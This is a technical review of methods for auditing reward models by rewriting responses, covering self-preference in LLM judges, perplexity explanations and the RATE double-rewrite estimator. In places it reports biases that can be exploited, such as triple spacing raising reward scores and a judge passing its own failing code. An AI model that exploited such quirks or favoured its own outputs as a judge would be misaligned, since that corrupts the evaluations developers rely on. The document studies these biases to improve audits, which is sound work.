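Training on another model's outputs passed on nearly the whole effect, while belonging to the same family passed on much less. If reward models behave similarly, a backbone trained on the rewriter's outputs is a bigger risk in an audit than one that is only from the same family. For example, a new Llama rewriter may have little in common with a reward model built on a Llama backbone from several years ago.

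Training on a large model's labels had a smaller effect than training on its text. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the students first on human-written answers, then on choices that GPT-4o and Gemini made between pairs of responses. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students learned from the large models' own answers. This makes it less likely that a reward model would learn a strong preference for GPT-4o's style just because GPT-4o labelled its data, though the experiment tested models trained to write text rather than reward models, which are trained to score it.

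Li and colleagues also tested how much of the preference depends on style. They had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' responses to remove the original style, format or wording while keeping the meaning, and used the newer Gemini 2.0 as a judge. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, removing style or format lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and removing the wording hardly changed it. Surface features seem to account for up to half of the preference in the first pair and about a fifth in the second. The rest could come from the content or from style that the rewriting failed to remove. Because a single model made all the rewrites, the experiment doesn't show whether judges would favour rewrites by a related model.

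Close relationships between rewriters and reward models may be most common inside the companies that build reward models. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot's average score on nine tests started at 54.1. The nine good Tulu-based reward models trained on suitable prompts raised it to about 60, while three Llama-based ones raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, even though the Llama-based models did better on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to build the reward model from the same lineage as the chatbot it will train. If a developer follows this advice and then uses the company's own chatbot as the rewriter in an audit, the rewriter and reward model will share weights and, quite possibly, preference data.

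## Is familiarity or low perplexity the reason?

Familiarity is the usual explanation for why models favour text by related models. Such text is easy for a model's backbone to predict, and predictable text scores well. If this were right, an auditor could use each rewrite's perplexity under the reward model's backbone to estimate how far to distrust the score. The explanation was first proposed for LLM judges, where it has decent support. In the most direct test on reward models, scores varied with how typical a response was of particular language models, but reward models responded no more strongly to their own backbone's style than other reward models did.

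### From self-recognition to perplexity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early test of whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries and was asked which was better and, separately, which one it had written. "Recognising" here means only answering the second question correctly. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time against summaries by people and the other two models, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones.

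The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it, roughly in a straight line. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2, swapping made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, and a later result is evidence against it. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by about 8%.

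Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper first circulated in October 2024, proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. They used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' responses, and measured how much better a judge agreed with people when people preferred the judge's own response:

bias = P(judge picks its own | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other | people preferred the other)

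When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other response, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The bias is the difference, 0.52.

To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with people's choices in the same group. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own response. They conclude that judges favour predictable text whoever wrote it, and that a judge's own text is very predictable to it.

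This part of the study left out GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its developer doesn't release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Four of the judges favored predictable text more than people did, but one of them, an early open model called oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own responses. A preference for low perplexity evidently doesn't always produce self-preference.

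Later studies of judges also find that perplexity matters, though they disagree about how much. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), models that checked maths solutions were more likely to reject those that were less predictable to them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. It also reports that judges still preferred English answers to Chinese ones when perplexity was equal. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), accounting for likelihood reduced the estimated same-family preference by 61%. Some of the apparent effect of perplexity could reflect quality, since clear, correct writing may also be easier to predict.

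### A likelihood measure of style

Fein and colleagues tested reward models with a measure designed to separate a model's particular style from text that every model finds predictable. It starts from the average log probability that a language model m assigns to a response y to a prompt x:

s_m(y | x) = (1 / bytes in y) · Σ log P_m(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens y_t of the response. Values closer to zero mean the text is more predictable to m. Perplexity is computed from the same sum divided by the number of tokens. But models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divide by the number of bytes (roughly, characters in English), which is the same for every model.

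On its own, s_m mostly shows how ordinary a text is. A response made of stock phrases is predictable to Llama, Gemma and Qwen alike. The researchers therefore subtract the median value for the other models in a panel:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

Suppose Llama 3.1 gives one response a log-probability of −0.30 per byte and another −0.50, while the other models' medians are −0.28 and −0.60. The first response is more predictable to Llama, but the second is unusually typical of Llama, because Llama's score is 0.10 above the median for the second and 0.02 below it for the first. A reward model that favoured the first response might simply favour ordinary English, whereas one that consistently favoured responses like the second would be rewarding something closer to Llama's own style.

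The panel had ten language models: three Gemma, three Llama and four Qwen. The researchers took 2,400 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, each with a preferred and a rejected response, for a total of 4,800 responses from 24 models. Five reward models scored every response. For each combination of reward model and language model, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between the score and Δs_m, which is 1 if the two put the responses in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

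The correlations were weak. Their absolute values, averaged over the ten language models, ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 across the reward models. Fein and colleagues describe the stronger values for single language models as 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, although the strongest negative one is −0.23. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in ranks associated with style, is about 1% on average and 14% for the strongest pairing. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and there were still significant ones when the researchers changed the panel or the way they averaged.

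One per cent could matter in an audit, even though it matters little when a developer ranks individual responses. Averaging over thousands of pairs removes random noise but leaves any shift that all the rewrites share. With a correlation of 0.19, a rewrite that is one standard deviation more typical of the language model would score very roughly 0.19 standard deviations higher. That could be as large as the effect of a target attribute that has little influence on the reward model's scores.

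### Do the scores follow the backbone?

If familiarity to the backbone were the cause, each reward model should correlate most strongly with the language model it was built on, or at least correlate with it more strongly than other reward models do. The published correlations in the table test this prediction. Bold marks a reward model's own backbone, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.02 or 0.03.

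| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | **0.19** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 0.17 | **0.06** | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.10 | 0.15 | **−0.05** | 0.37 |
| Allen AI, on Llama 3.1 8B | **0.11** | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Comparing reward models within each column gives little support for familiarity as the reason, even though three of the four bold figures are positive. The Skywork model built on Llama has a correlation of 0.19 with Llama's style, only slightly above the 0.17 for the one built on Qwen3 8B. Of the five reward models, the one built on Qwen3 0.6B has the lowest correlation with Qwen3 0.6B. The reward model built on DeBERTa, an older network outside all three families, correlates more strongly with Qwen3 8B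 than the one built on Qwen3 8B does.

The Skywork models make the fairest comparison because they share a training pipeline but have different backbones. For the Llama-based model, the correlation with Llama's style is 0.11 higher than the correlation with Qwen3 8B's style (0.19 − 0.08). For the model built on Qwen3 8B, the gap is also 0.11 (0.17 − 0.06). With Qwen3 0.6B's style in place of Qwen3 8B's, the gaps are 0.14 and 0.15 respectively. If the models preferred their own backbone's style, the gap would be larger for the Llama-based model, but it isn't in either comparison.

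All five reward models have their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, although none of them uses it as a backbone. Perhaps annotators, or the models that label preference data, favor writing like Qwen2.5 7B's. Differences in ability could also explain the pattern, since subtracting the panel median can't remove them. A capable model may be relatively good at predicting good answers, which reward models should score highly. The tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B fits this explanation, since its correlations with all five reward models are slightly negative. Gemma 2 9B fits it less well, because it is much larger but has correlations of −0.12 and −0.23 with two of the reward models.

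Age seems to matter as well as ability. The two Llama 2 models correlate positively with the old DeBERTa-based reward model (0.14 and 0.16) and negatively with the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 (−0.18 and −0.21), so Skywork gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2. This may be because the two reward models learned from preference data from different periods, with responses written by different models.

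These correlations pool responses to different prompts, but reward scores are only comparable within a prompt. If Qwen models are relatively good at predicting code and a reward model gives coding answers high scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even if style has no effect. Fein and colleagues' work on length shows how misleading pooling can be. An earlier correction method cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but among responses to the same prompt the correlation went from 0.10 to 0.12. Audits compare two versions of an answer to one prompt, so they need the correlation within prompts.

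The same paper also contains an audit in which the rewriter shares weights with some of the reward models. To test for length bias, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems and then rewrite its correct solutions to be more verbose. They recorded how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one. Verbosity lowered this rate by 7.5 percentage points for the Llama-based Skywork model, 25 points for Allen AI's model, which has the same backbone, and about 12 and 14 points for the two Qwen-based models. If sharing weights with the rewriter raises scores, the effect is too small here to distinguish from other differences between the reward models. But Llama also wrote the original and incorrect solutions, so its style was present on both sides of every comparison and any effect on scores may have cancelled out.

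### Does the bias resist linear correction?

Fein and colleagues class sensitivity to model style as a bias that resists simple correction. The correction they have in mind works on h, the list of numbers that represents a response just before the reward model turns it into a score. For length, they averaged h over verbose answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then removed from every response:

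h′ = h − (p · h) p

The Allen AI model's accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%. A similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging to nearly zero. Before it, starting a correct answer with an expression of doubt had lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, was harder to fix. Whenever removing a direction reduced agreement with users' mistakes, it also caused another problem, such as less agreement when users were right.

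The evidence on style comes from linear classifiers that Fein and colleagues trained to separate two groups of texts using h. After training one, they removed the direction it had found and trained another. The first classifiers had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85 for style, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for length, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Fein and colleagues take this to mean that no single direction captures style. They add that style is entangled with content and probably has several sources that vary with the prompt.

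The second round of classifiers supports this less well. With one direction removed, the AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, at least as close to guessing as the range for length (0.51 to 0.77). So that direction held most of what a linear classifier could find, though this may be only part of the style. A more direct test would remove the direction and check whether the correlations between style and reward shrink. For now, "resistant" is a reasonable guess about style, but it has weaker support than the same claim about sycophancy.

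### Self-preference at similar perplexity

Another way to test familiarity is to compare texts that are about equally predictable to a judge and see whether it still favours its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that decide whether a response meets a specific criterion. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criterion was whether a program passes a given test, so running the program showed whether the judge was right. GPT-5 wrongly marked 38% of its own programs' failed tests as passed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20.

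Pombal and colleagues ran the perplexity test on nine open models because GPT-5's probabilities aren't available. They sorted the texts each judge had seen into four groups by perplexity. If predictability were the whole cause, the ratio within each group would be about 1. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on a set of medical conversations and 0.94 on an instruction-following test. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own texts to give reliable ratios.

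The programming result is evidence against familiarity as a full explanation, but a quarter of all texts is a wide group, and a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable ones within it. The other two results provide little evidence. On the medical conversations, the nine judges' overall ratios already averaged about 1, so there was hardly any self-preference to explain.

Self-recognition separated the cases better. When a judge correctly identified a program as its own, the ratio was 1.88, and when it didn't, the ratio was 0.72. But recognition may not have caused the leniency. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and later miss the fault for the same reason, whether or not it recognizes the program as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested a similar explanation by checking how often judges that got a question wrong also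 voted for other models' wrong answers to it. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty on such questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

### Why a reward model can differ from a judge

An LLM judge gives its verdict by predicting a token. Wataoka and colleagues, for example, compared the probabilities a judge assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token. The output layer that produces the verdict also determines how predictable the model finds a text. A reward model no longer has that layer, and the Bradley–Terry formula used to train it contains no term for the probability of the text. The backbone's representation may still contain information about predictability, but this information affects the score only if it has some weight after training, and that weight could be positive or negative.

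A reward model can also learn features of a style directly from preference data, as with the lists in the first section. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies exclamation marks and bold type as other features that reward models tend to favour. Rewrites with these features may also have low perplexity under the backbone, but that wouldn't be why they score well.

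Self-recognition is even harder to extend to reward models. A reward model does not write text, is not asked who wrote a response, and scores one response at a time. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time instead of pairs, only GPT-4 could still identify its own with any success. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two responses than when they assessed one alone.

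Reward models do seem to inherit some familiarity from the backbone, but only of a general kind. Christian and colleagues (2025) studied single-word answers and found that reward models tend to score common English words higher than rare ones. This held for all ten reward models on a question about the best thing ever, and for seven of the ten on a question about the worst, so the pleasantness of common words doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that the probabilities the backbone assigns to words may influence the score.

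Common words are predictable to every backbone, so a preference for them wouldn't favour models from the reward model's own family, and subtracting the panel median would remove its effect from the results of Fein and colleagues. The preference could still distort an audit. All three of van Nuenen's rewriting models made human stories more predictable to GPT-2. If reward models treat whole responses as they treat single words, most of them would score most rewrites slightly higher than the originals, and choosing a rewriter from another family wouldn't prevent this.

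### How much likelihood explains

Likelihood may account for more than half of judges' same-family preference, based on the 61% reduction reported in *Who Judges Matters*. No equivalent figure exists for reward models. To get one, researchers would need to measure the preference that Malik and colleagues found for a backbone's own family, then measure it again among responses that are equally predictable to the backbone.

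Fein and colleagues' published correlations suggest that the figure would be small. For likelihood to explain the lean, text from a backbone's family would have to be unusually predictable to that backbone, which is plausible, and reward models built on that backbone would have to favour such text more than other reward models do. In the Skywork comparison, that extra preference is 0.00 for one pair of reward models and slightly in the wrong direction for the other. The margin of error on these differences is perhaps 0.05, and Malik and colleagues describe the lean as slight, so likelihood could still explain some or even most of it. But the reward model results don't require that explanation, and shared preference data would explain several of them better, such as the high correlations with Qwen2.5 7B.

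An auditor therefore can't rely on perplexity under the backbone to show which rewrites to distrust. A rewrite with high perplexity under the backbone may still be full of habits that the reward model learned to score highly from preference data. Measuring how typical a rewrite is of its rewriter would be more informative, but this requires the rewriter's probabilities. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models are also sensitive to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but couldn't test this because the companies don't provide those probabilities. The audits in the first section mostly used rewriters from these companies.

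## When does the rewriter's style distort the estimated effect, and when does it cancel?

The rewriter's style cancels out of the estimated effect if both versions of a response carry it to the same degree. An original and its rewrite don't carry it equally, so comparing them can distort the estimate. Comparing two rewrites can avoid this problem, though not for every attribute.

### An original against its rewrite

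Let t be the true effect of the attribute on the score, and let b be the number of points that one pass through the rewriter adds through style and other off-target changes. Suppose for now that both are the same for every response. If a response has the attribute and scores s, removing the attribute costs t and the rewriter's style earns b, so the rewrite scores s − t + b. The auditor subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it:

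s − (s − t + b) = t − b

A response that lacks the attribute gains both t and b when the rewriter adds it:

(s + t + b) − s = t + b

The rewriter's style therefore counts against the attribute in the first group and in its favour in the second. If n₁ responses had the attribute and n₀ lacked it, out of n in total, the single-rewrite estimate for the whole dataset is

[n₁(t − b) + n₀(t + b)] / n = t + b(n₀ − n₁)/n

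If the true effect is 0.20, the style bonus is 0.30, and 70% of the responses in the dataset originally had the attribute, the estimate is −0.10 for those responses, 0.50 for the rest and 0.08 overall. The reward model would appear to penalize the attribute, reward it strongly or barely respond to it, depending on which responses the auditor had.

With equal numbers in the two groups, the last term is zero and the overall estimate is exactly 0.20. Each group's estimate is still off by 0.30, but an auditor who reports only the average will not see this error. An auditor who reports the groups separately may mistake it for a real asymmetry in the reward model. Reber and colleagues point out that a reward model could respond differently to gaining an attribute than to losing it, as human preferences are often asymmetric. But a single-rewrite audit would show a gap of 2b between the groups even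 if the reward model had no such asymmetry.

Balancing the groups also fails to cancel the style effect if b differs between them. If b is b₁ for responses that had the attribute and b₀ for those that lacked it, the estimate becomes t + (n₀b₀ − n₁b₁)/n. A rewriter usually improves a rough original more than a polished one, so b is likely to differ when one group's originals are rougher than the other's.

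### Comparing rewrites with rewrites

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) sends each response through the rewriter twice. The first pass reverses the attribute and the second restores it. The auditor compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. For a response that had the attribute, the first rewrite scores s − t + b, as before. If the second pass restores the attribute and adds no further style, its result scores s + b, and the difference is t. For a response that lacked the attribute, the difference is (s + t + b) − (s + b), which is also t. The style bonus cancels in every pair, so the balance of the dataset no longer affects the estimate.

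In one of the published samples, the original answer, about seafood soup, begins "Alright." GPT-4o's positive version begins "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a wonderful example", and its negative version begins "Certainly! Bouillabaisse is a disappointing example". Sun and colleagues found that "certainly" is characteristic of GPT-4o's writing. In a single-rewrite estimate, any points the reward model gives for the word would be counted as an effect of positive sentiment, but the double-rewrite estimate compares two rewrites that both contain it.

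To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as topic), and features ξ that it may change (such as grammar). They then make two assumptions. The first is that each pass replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum, with W and ξ in separate terms:

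R(x, y) = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

Write ξ′ for the features after the first pass and ξ″ for those after the second. The expected difference between the version with the attribute and the version without it, for a response that had it, is then

R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z) + E[R₂(x, ξ″)] − E[R₂(x, ξ′)]

Both draws come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel on average, leaving only the effect of changing W. Because the reward is a sum, this effect is the same in the original's wording as in the rewriter's. The same steps work for responses that lacked the attribute. The double-rewrite estimate is therefore unbiased, and its random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. The estimate from any one pair can still be off, since the two draws may differ.

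Under the first assumption, the draw must not depend on the direction of the rewrite or on the style of the input text. That text may be a person's prose in the first pass, but in the second it is the rewriter's own. Tian's conversation experiments suggest that models respond to the style of preceding text, so the two passes could produce different amounts of the rewriter's style. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient, not necessary. The style's effect would still cancel if the average reward for ξ were the same after both passes.

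This argument holds regardless of how the rewriter and the reward model are related. If they share weights, b might be very large, but it would cancel as completely as a small one. The relationship affects the estimate only through whatever does not cancel.

### The typo experiment

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote the reviews twice, and FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, scored them.

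One review with typos in 30% of its words began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening "It was", as instructed, but also fixed every typo, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite put "It was" back and left the score at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points, while the double-rewrite estimate is 0. For a clean review that started with a consonant, the original, first rewrite and second rewrite scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the single-rewrite estimate is 0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.1.

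In these two reviews, b is 2.0 for the one that had the attribute and 0 for the one that lacked it, so averaging them would still give a single-rewrite estimate of −1.0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate also fell further below zero as Reber and colleagues put typos in more of the words. A plain comparison of the original reviews did the same, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

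Typos, however, are an easy case for double rewriting. The first pass fixes them, so the second has none left to fix, and changing the first word of a review takes hardly any new text in either direction. But a rewriter can repeat a habit of phrasing on the second pass, and changing many other attributes requires whole new sentences. The experiment is strong evidence that RATE removes one-off corrections, but weaker evidence that it removes a rewriter's habitual style.

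Reber and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind. In one, a sentiment classifier stood in for the reward model, and the attribute was length, which should have little effect on the classifier. In the other, the reward model was ArmoRM and the attribute was helpfulness. In both, they gradually strengthened a correlation between the attribute and another property, such as positive sentiment. Single rewriting did fairly well. Its estimate stayed near zero in the first test, though it drifted downwards, and was nearly constant in the second. But both datasets always had equal numbers of responses with and without the attribute, so b(n₀ − n₁)/n was zero throughout. An unbalanced dataset would have been a harder test for single rewriting.

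### Length in the ELI5 answers

RATE also gives quite different results from single rewriting on ordinary data. In one example from ELI5, a dataset of long-form answers to questions, ArmoRM gave a short, uncapitalised answer about first-person shooter games a score of 0.11672. GPT-4o's longer rewrite of that answer scored 0.15462, and its shortened version of the longer rewrite scored 0.14736.

- Single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length: 0.15462 − 0.11672 = 0.0379
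- Double-rewrite estimate: 0.15462 − 0.14736 = 0.0073

About four fifths of the apparent effect of length remained after GPT-4o made the answer short again, so that part must come from something else that changed, such as the tidier grammar or GPT-4o's phrasing. For scale, *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for studying the internals of reward models, reports average differences of 0.02 to 0.10 between the two responses in ArmoRM's test pairs. The single-rewrite estimate is within that range, so an auditor would take it for a substantial preference, but the double-rewrite estimate is well below the range.

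ArmoRM's design suggests that the effect would be small. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it to predict 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness and correctness. They subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

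Reber and colleagues published the scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, four short and four long. Averaging them gives:

| Original answers | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four short ones | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long ones | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

The two overall estimates differ even though the sample is balanced. After both passes, the short answers scored 0.025 higher on average than they had originally, while the long ones scored 0.009 lower. Both changes raise the single-rewrite estimate, so they don't cancel. The long answers may have lost points because GPT-4o cut details in the first pass and couldn't recover them in the second. Eight answers are too few to establish the effect of length, but they show that b can have opposite signs in the two groups.

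### What double rewriting leaves behind

If the second pass adds style worth another c points, the double-rewrite estimate is t + c for responses that had the attribute and t − c for those that lacked it. Over the whole dataset it is t + c(n₁ − n₀)/n. This is the single-rewrite error with the sign reversed, and it can also cancel in the average when the dataset is balanced. The error is probably small, since the first pass added nearly all of ChatGPT's detectable style in the paraphrasing tests by Tripto and colleagues.

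Attributes that need more new text in one direction than the other cause a more stubborn error. Length is one of them. Suppose the rewriter's style earns b points in the short version and b + d in the long one. For an answer that was long to begin with, the double-rewrite estimate is

(s + b + d) − (s − t + b) = t + d

and for one that was short it is

(s + t + b + d) − (s + b) = t + d

Double rewriting gives the same wrong estimate, t + d, for every response, so changing the balance of the dataset doesn't help and comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the error. Single rewriting gives t − b for one group and t + b + d for the other. If b is the same for both groups, these average t + d/2 in a balanced dataset, which is half the error of double rewriting.

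A relationship between the two models also distorts the estimate here. The higher a reward model scores the rewriter's phrasing, the more it rewards the extra sentences, and the larger d becomes. The same could happen with complexity or formality.

Whether d is an error depends partly on how the effect is defined. Every longer answer is written in some style, and Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction helps define the attribute. An auditor who wants to know how the reward model scores long answers by GPT-4o might accept t + d. But an auditor interested in long answers in general can't count d as part of the effect, because another rewriter could give a different value.

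The second assumption fails if the attribute raises the reward only in text written in the rewriter's style. Suppose the rewriter writes formally, and bullet points add 0.20 points to a formal answer but nothing to a chatty one. Both versions in a double-rewrite comparison are formal, so the estimate is 0.20, even though bullet points add nothing to the original, chatty responses. This estimate could still be useful if the reward model will be used to train a chatbot that writes like the rewriter. A linear head doesn't rule out such interactions, because each value it adds up can depend on a combination of attribute and style.

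Sometimes the second rewrite doesn't restore the attribute. One of the published helpfulness samples starts with a summary of a conversation about treating anxiety, which scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. GPT-4o's attempt to make this helpful again was a request for more details about the pills, which scored 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate for this response is −0.007, as if helpfulness slightly lowered the score, while the single-rewrite estimate is 0.117. The single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to the truth. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites, which would catch a failure this obvious.

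### One rewrite in each direction

An auditor could instead ask for two rewrites of the same original, one with the attribute and one without. Each is one pass from the original, so the second can't accumulate more style than the first or be affected by details the first has lost. If every pass adds b, then b cancels and the estimate is t for every response.

The catch is that one of the two requests asks for an attribute the response already has. Told to make a cheerful answer cheerful, the rewriter may change very little, so that this pass adds only b′ points instead of b. A response that had the attribute then gives

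(s + b′) − (s − t + b) = t − (b − b′)

and a response that lacked it gives t + (b − b′). This is the single-rewrite error again, with b − b′ in place of b. If the rewriter returns such responses unchanged, b′ is zero and the design is no better than single rewriting. For an attribute that is a matter of degree, there is also a risk of overshooting, since the "longer" version of an already long answer is longer still.

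The table compares the three designs using the earlier example, with a true effect of 0.20, a style bonus of 0.30 and the attribute present in 70% of the originals:

| How the rewriter behaves | Single rewrite | Double rewrite | One rewrite each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass leaves the same style | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A second pass adds another 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Versions with the attribute gain another 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
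| A pass that keeps the attribute adds only 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

None of the three designs removes the extra 0.10 in the third row.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the original responses, the rewrites, and the rewrites of rewrites. The originals therefore share the rewriter's style, which should make b small. But because every text in the audit is in that style, the audit can't detect whether the reward model treats an attribute differently in other prose.

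A similar imbalance can arise when developers use rewrites to correct a reward model. *RewardExplainer* creates training pairs by leaving the preferred response unchanged and rewriting the rejected one to contain an unwanted feature, such as superficial padding. The reward model then learns to score the rewritten response lower. If the rewriter's style appears only in the rejected responses, the reward model may learn to penalise that style along with the feature.

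### How closely GPT-4o is related to RATE's reward models

Reber and colleagues tested three reward models on ordinary data: FsfairX, ArmoRM and one from NCSOFT. None is known to share weights with GPT-4o. FsfairX is built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to its model card, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1* (2024).

The other two appear to descend from FsfairX. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) made the NCSOFT model by training another reward model and merging its weights with those of FsfairX. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on the frozen backbone of a Llama 3 reward model by Hanze Dong and colleagues. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, identifies FsfairX as a Llama 3 reward model from the same group. Agreement among the three reward models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independently built models would be.

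They do have a connection to OpenAI's models through preference data. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) list the ten datasets used to train their Llama 3 reward model, which contain about 849,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 labelled about 62% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 another 6%. The reward model could have learned to favour GPT-4o's style from these labels, though perhaps only slightly, since in Li and colleagues' experiments labels passed on much less of a preference than text did.

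The same mix includes HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, from which Reber and colleagues also took responses to rewrite. The reward models may have trained on some of these originals. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorise some of their training pairs, so an original's score could reflect how people judged that response. A single-rewrite estimate compares this score with the score of a new text. Double rewriting avoids the problem because it compares two new texts.

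The NCSOFT model's extra training data could have had the opposite effect. Park and colleagues wanted to teach evaluators not to prefer polished but wrong answers, so they created 8,504 pairs in which the bad response had an appealing style and a serious error. GPT-4 wrote 7,460 (88%) of the bad responses, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. The good responses came from GPT-3.5 or existing datasets. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize GPT-4's style as well as the errors.

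Based on their RATE results, Reber and colleagues suggest that the NCSOFT model, which was meant to correct biases in FsfairX, may have penalised complexity. The rewriter's style might partly explain this finding. Making a response more complex requires a lot of new text, so the complex version probably contains more of GPT-4o's style than the simple one. If the reward model gives that style lower scores, d is negative, and RATE would report a penalty for complexity even if complexity itself had no effect on the score. Reber and colleagues used only GPT-4o as a rewriter, but repeating the audit with one whose style differs from GPT-4's would test this explanation.

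## Does using rewriters from several families solve the problem?

Using rewriters from several families solves part of the problem. An auditor can spot an effect that appears with one rewriter and disappears with the others, but can't detect a stylistic tendency that all the rewriters share. Even when an effect appears with every rewriter, the estimate of its size may still be wrong.

Most published audits use rewriters from a single company. Wang and colleagues used models from three companies and published the results for each, so readers can see how much the findings depend on the choice of rewriter.

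### A search with one rewriter and a test with three

Wang and colleagues expected rewriters from different providers to make less correlated off-target changes, so an effect that appeared with several of them would more likely come from the attribute itself. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters, and audited Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

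The audit looks for unknown biases instead of testing a fixed list. For each of 20 topics, small and large open models answer a set of prompts, and a language model proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring answers. A rewriter adds each attribute to a sample of answers. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one. An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score while the judge usually prefers the answer without it. A language model then suggests variations on the most promising candidates for another round. One search started with typos, which lowered the score by 0.40. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. That led to triple spaces between words, which raised the score by 0.41 although the judge chose the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time.

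To save money, the researchers used only GPT-5 mini for rewrites during the search. They added Claude and Grok for validation on new prompts, where a candidate had to pass on the pooled results of all three rewriters. Seventeen candidates from seven topics passed this step and a manual check. In a final test on unseen prompts, ten of the 17 were significant at p = 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge.

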